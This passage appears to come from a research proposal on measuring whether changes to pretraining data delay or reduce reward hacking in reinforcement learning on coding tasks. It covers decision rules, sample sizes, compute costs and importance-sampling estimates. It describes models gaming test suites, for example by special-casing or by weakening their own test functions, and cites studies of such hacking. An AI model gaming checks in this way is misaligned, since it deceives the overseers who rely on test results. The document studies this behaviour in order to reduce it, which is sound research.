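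Each environment also needs a copy in which no exploit works, like the one Jose and Stastny used as a control. If the model in one arm learns more slowly there, the change to its pretraining data has made it worse at programming, which could also affect its reward hacking.

### What to measure

The group should measure the exploit rate before reinforcement learning, then record the exploit rate, the kind of exploit and the true task score at every step. Capability tests on the finished models should cover writing and maintaining tests.

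A fixed threshold of 10% of rollouts suits this experiment better than two existing definitions of the onset of hacking. *SimHack* defines onset as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts are hacks, but a run that levels off at 19%, as one of Khalifa and colleagues' did, would never reach that threshold. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* counts a run as hacking once exploits outnumber correct answers. That definition depends on programming ability, so a filter that made the model a worse programmer would make hacking appear to start earlier.

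The group should also test the finished models on tasks they haven't trained on. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) does this with ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks whose tests contradict the instructions. An honest solution fails these tests, so passing them is evidence of hacking. This means no judge has to assess the model's intentions.

### Reduced, delayed or no effect

The sketch shows how the exploit rate might change over 400 steps. Each character covers 25 steps, and a taller block means a higher exploit rate. The first line is the random-removal arm, and the others are possible results for targeted removal.

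```text
Training step     0   100 200 300 400
Random removal    ▁▁▂▄▆▇▇▇▇▇▇▇▇▇▇▇▇
No effect         ▁▁▂▄▆▇▇▇▇▇▇▇▇▇▇▇▇
Delayed           ▁▁▁▁▁▁▁▂▄▆▇▇▇▇▇▇▇
Reduced           ▁▁▂▃▃▃▃▃▃▃▃▃▃▃▃▃▃
Undecided         ▁▁▁▁▁▁▁▁▁▁▁▁▁▁▁▁▁
```

If the rate of reward hacking stays near zero throughout the run, filtering or relabelling may have prevented it or only delayed it past the end of the run. The researchers would have to keep training to find out which.

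It should fix its decision rule before training starts. One reasonable rule compares targeted with random removal as follows:

- Reduced: exploits level off at least 25 percentage points lower, and the gap remains when the runs are twice as long.
- Delayed: onset comes at least 30% later, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference in plateaus lies within 25 points either way.
- No effect: the intervals for both differences lie entirely within those margins.
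- Undecided: anything else.

For the first two verdicts, the interval for the difference should also exclude zero. An arm that hacks both later and less counts as reduced. The margins are judgements, but "no effect" should require evidence that any effect is small, because small experiments often miss real differences. A treatment that crosses the same margins in the opposite direction would count as having made hacking worse, which is the main worry about labels.

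The group should plot every run as well as the average. If half the runs reach a hacking rate of 80% and the other half never hack, the average levels off at 40%, even though no single run does. That would still be a benefit, but a developer who trains only one model couldn't rely on getting a lower rate.

### How many rollouts the starting rate needs

If the model trained on the unmodified data exploits the tests in 1 of every 10,000 rollouts, a sample of 100,000 rollouts would contain about 10 exploits. Counts of rare, independent events vary by about their square root, so the error would be about 3.2, or about a third of the count.

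Comparing two arms takes more rollouts. If removing 45% of the evasive code cuts the exploit rate by 45%, the filtered arm should produce 0.55n exploits for every n in the unfiltered arm. The difference is 0.45n, with a standard error of √(1.55n). For the difference to equal two standard errors, n has to be about 31, which takes 310,000 rollouts per arm at one exploit per 10,000 rollouts. Even then, the comparison would miss the difference about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting it takes about 600,000 rollouts per arm. If an arm produces no exploits in 100,000 rollouts, the group can conclude only that the rate is probably below 3 in 100,000.

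These figures apply when exploits are spread evenly over the problems. If a few problems produce most of the exploits, repeated attempts at the same problem add less information, so it is better to sample more problems. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (*SimHack*) sampled 1,024 answers to each of 992 problems, about a million in all. Their figures for a 4-billion-parameter model imply that a sample that size takes at most 1,000 A100 hours, which is affordable.

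A limited budget is still better spent on repeated training runs than on measuring the starting rate precisely, because that rate didn't reliably predict onset in those experiments.

### How many training runs each arm needs

In *SimHack*, the average error between two sets of five runs was 24%, and it reached 45% for one ordering of the problems. The 24% average corresponds to a standard error of about 30%, so with five runs per arm, onset would have to move by about 60% to be distinguishable from chance. With 20 runs per arm, a shift of 30% would be enough.

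Repeating reinforcement learning is cheaper than repeating midtraining, but it can't replace it. If every run in an arm starts from one midtrained model, they all share whatever that model learned by luck. For m midtraining runs with r reinforcement learning runs from each, the variance of the arm's average is:

```text
variance = V_mid / m + V_RL / (m · r)
```

V_mid is the variance between midtrained models, and V_RL is the variance between reinforcement learning runs from the same model. Increasing r shrinks only the second term. Three midtraining runs per arm, with seven reinforcement learning runs from each, would be a reasonable start. Those 21 reinforcement learning runs are enough to detect a shift in onset of about 30% if the midtrained models differ little. If they differ a lot, each arm needs more midtrained models.

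With six arms and two environments, one for familiar exploits and one for unfamiliar ones, this comes to 252 reinforcement learning runs. A 4-billion-parameter run in *SimHack* took about 49 A100 hours and averaged just under 200 steps. At 7 billion parameters and 800 steps, each run would take about 350 hours, and all 252 would take about 88,000. Midtraining adds 65,000 H100 hours. If both kinds of chip cost $2 an hour, the total is about $306,000, excluding the sealed controls and staff. Doing only one midtraining run per arm, and one reinforcement learning run per arm in each environment, would reduce the total to about $52,000, but the group could hardly tell a filter's effect from luck.

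The SimHack simulator predicts onset from a few small training runs, with an average error of 11%. Deng and colleagues tested it on changes in model size, learning rate, problem order and number of rollouts, but not on changes in pretraining data. The group could therefore use it to help choose a training set-up, but should rely on the real runs to judge whether the filter worked.

### Estimating rarer exploits by importance sampling

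Importance sampling estimates the rate of a rare event by making it more common and then correcting for the change. Suppose one answer in a million begins with a plan to fool the checker, and a fifth of those answers carry it out. The exploit rate is then 1 in 5 million, so direct sampling would take about 5 million answers to produce one exploit.

Now suppose a second model writes that opening a tenth of the time. The group takes 1,000 openings from it and lets the original model finish each answer. About 100 contain the plan, and 20 of those lead to an exploit. Each exploit counts for only 0.000001/0.1, or 0.00001, because the opening is that much rarer in the original model. The estimate is 20 × 0.00001/1,000, or 1 in 5 million, which is correct. In general:

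```text
estimate = average of  E · p(opening) / q(opening)
```

E is 1 if the answer contains an exploit and 0 otherwise. The original model writes the opening with probability p, and the second model writes it with probability q.

EleutherAI tried this while fine-tuning GPT-OSS 20B on exploits. It made the second model by training a copy on exploits with the reasoning left out. The copy still reasoned when asked to and often started by planning an exploit. The table compares the estimates with the rates EleutherAI found by direct sampling.

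| Checkpoint | Estimated rate | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.029% |
| 6 | 0.005% | 0.3% |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% |
| 25 | 0.031% | 1.1% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 100 | 110% | 44% |

The estimates were two to five orders of magnitude too low at the first three checkpoints and later too high, at one point above 100%. The early estimates were too low because the openings about cheating missed the accidental exploits that were most common at first.

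The trend over the first few checkpoints was more useful, and EleutherAI used it to correctly separate the exploits that later passed 10% from those that didn't. But there were only 16 cases, and the task mostly amounted to distinguishing a model trained on exploits from models that weren't. EleutherAI hasn't tested the method on reinforcement learning.

The bias could be a bigger problem than the noise when comparing the arms. A filter might prevent planned exploits but not accidental ones, in which case importance sampling would show a large drop while the true rate barely changed. The group could use importance sampling to track trends within a run, with the same pool of openings for every arm, but should rely on direct sampling for the starting rate.

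### Ways to get a misleading result

The pretraining data will seem not to matter if the loophole is too easy or too hard to find. Every arm may hack within a few steps if the prompt describes the loophole. Without a description, Olmo 3 might well never find it in any arm, because Golechha and colleagues reported hacking only after the model had read about the exploits. The group should therefore pilot each environment on the untouched arm and choose one where hacking usually appears, but not immediately. The discovery formula suggests aiming for between one and ten expected exploits in the first part of the run.

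Easier problems can delay reward hacking, and that delay can be mistaken for the effect of a filter. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions*, Wong, Engels and Nanda trained the same model on problem sets of different difficulty. When the model initially solved the problems 20% of the time, every unmonitored run learned to hack. When it initially solved them 49% of the time, only 60% of runs did, and hacking began about 70 steps later on average. If an arm's data made its model better at programming, the model could start hacking later for that reason alone. The group should choose problems that the untouched model sometimes solves, and compare the arms' honest success rates before attributing any difference in hacking to the filter.

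Easy tasks don't always protect a model, though. In Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a small Llama model earned the ordinary reward for following writing instructions, plus a hidden bonus for using the word "silver". It took 77 steps to use the word in half of its answers when it could gradually improve at the instructions, 47 when it could already follow them perfectly, and 38 when they were nearly impossible. The model could still gain from the bonus after mastering the task, whereas exploiting a simple pass-or-fail test suite earns nothing extra on a task that the model always solves.

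Runs can also stop too soon. In another of Prime Intellect's experiments, "copper" appeared in 0.31% of the model's stories at first and in half of them after 45 steps of being rewarded. "Tuesday" rose from 0.16% to 47.7% by step 100, and was still rising when the run ended there. Someone who stopped at step 50 could have mistaken the delay for a reduction. *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* (2026) likewise notes that some loopholes are discovered only after tens of updates. Wong and colleagues extended their runs on easy problems from 400 to 800 steps and found little change. Any claim that reward hacking has been reduced needs this kind of check.

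A plateau may not be final. In some of Golechha and colleagues' long runs, the model learned to hack, its reward collapsed to almost zero, and it then learned to hack again more robustly. A run that ended during the collapse would look like a success.

Finally, the detector that cleaned the corpus shouldn't also count the exploits. If it misses special-casing in human code, it will leave that code in the training data and miss the same trick in the rollouts, so the filter will look better than it is. Running the code is safer. Deng and colleagues checked whether the model's own test function accepted a placeholder that always returned 0, rejected a correct solution, or was weaker than the real tests. People should also read a sample of rollouts from every arm. Hu and colleagues read 400 that their criterion had flagged and confirmed all of them as hacks, but that checks only precision. To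 find the hacks a detector misses, readers also need unflagged rollouts, and they shouldn't know which arm each rollout came from.
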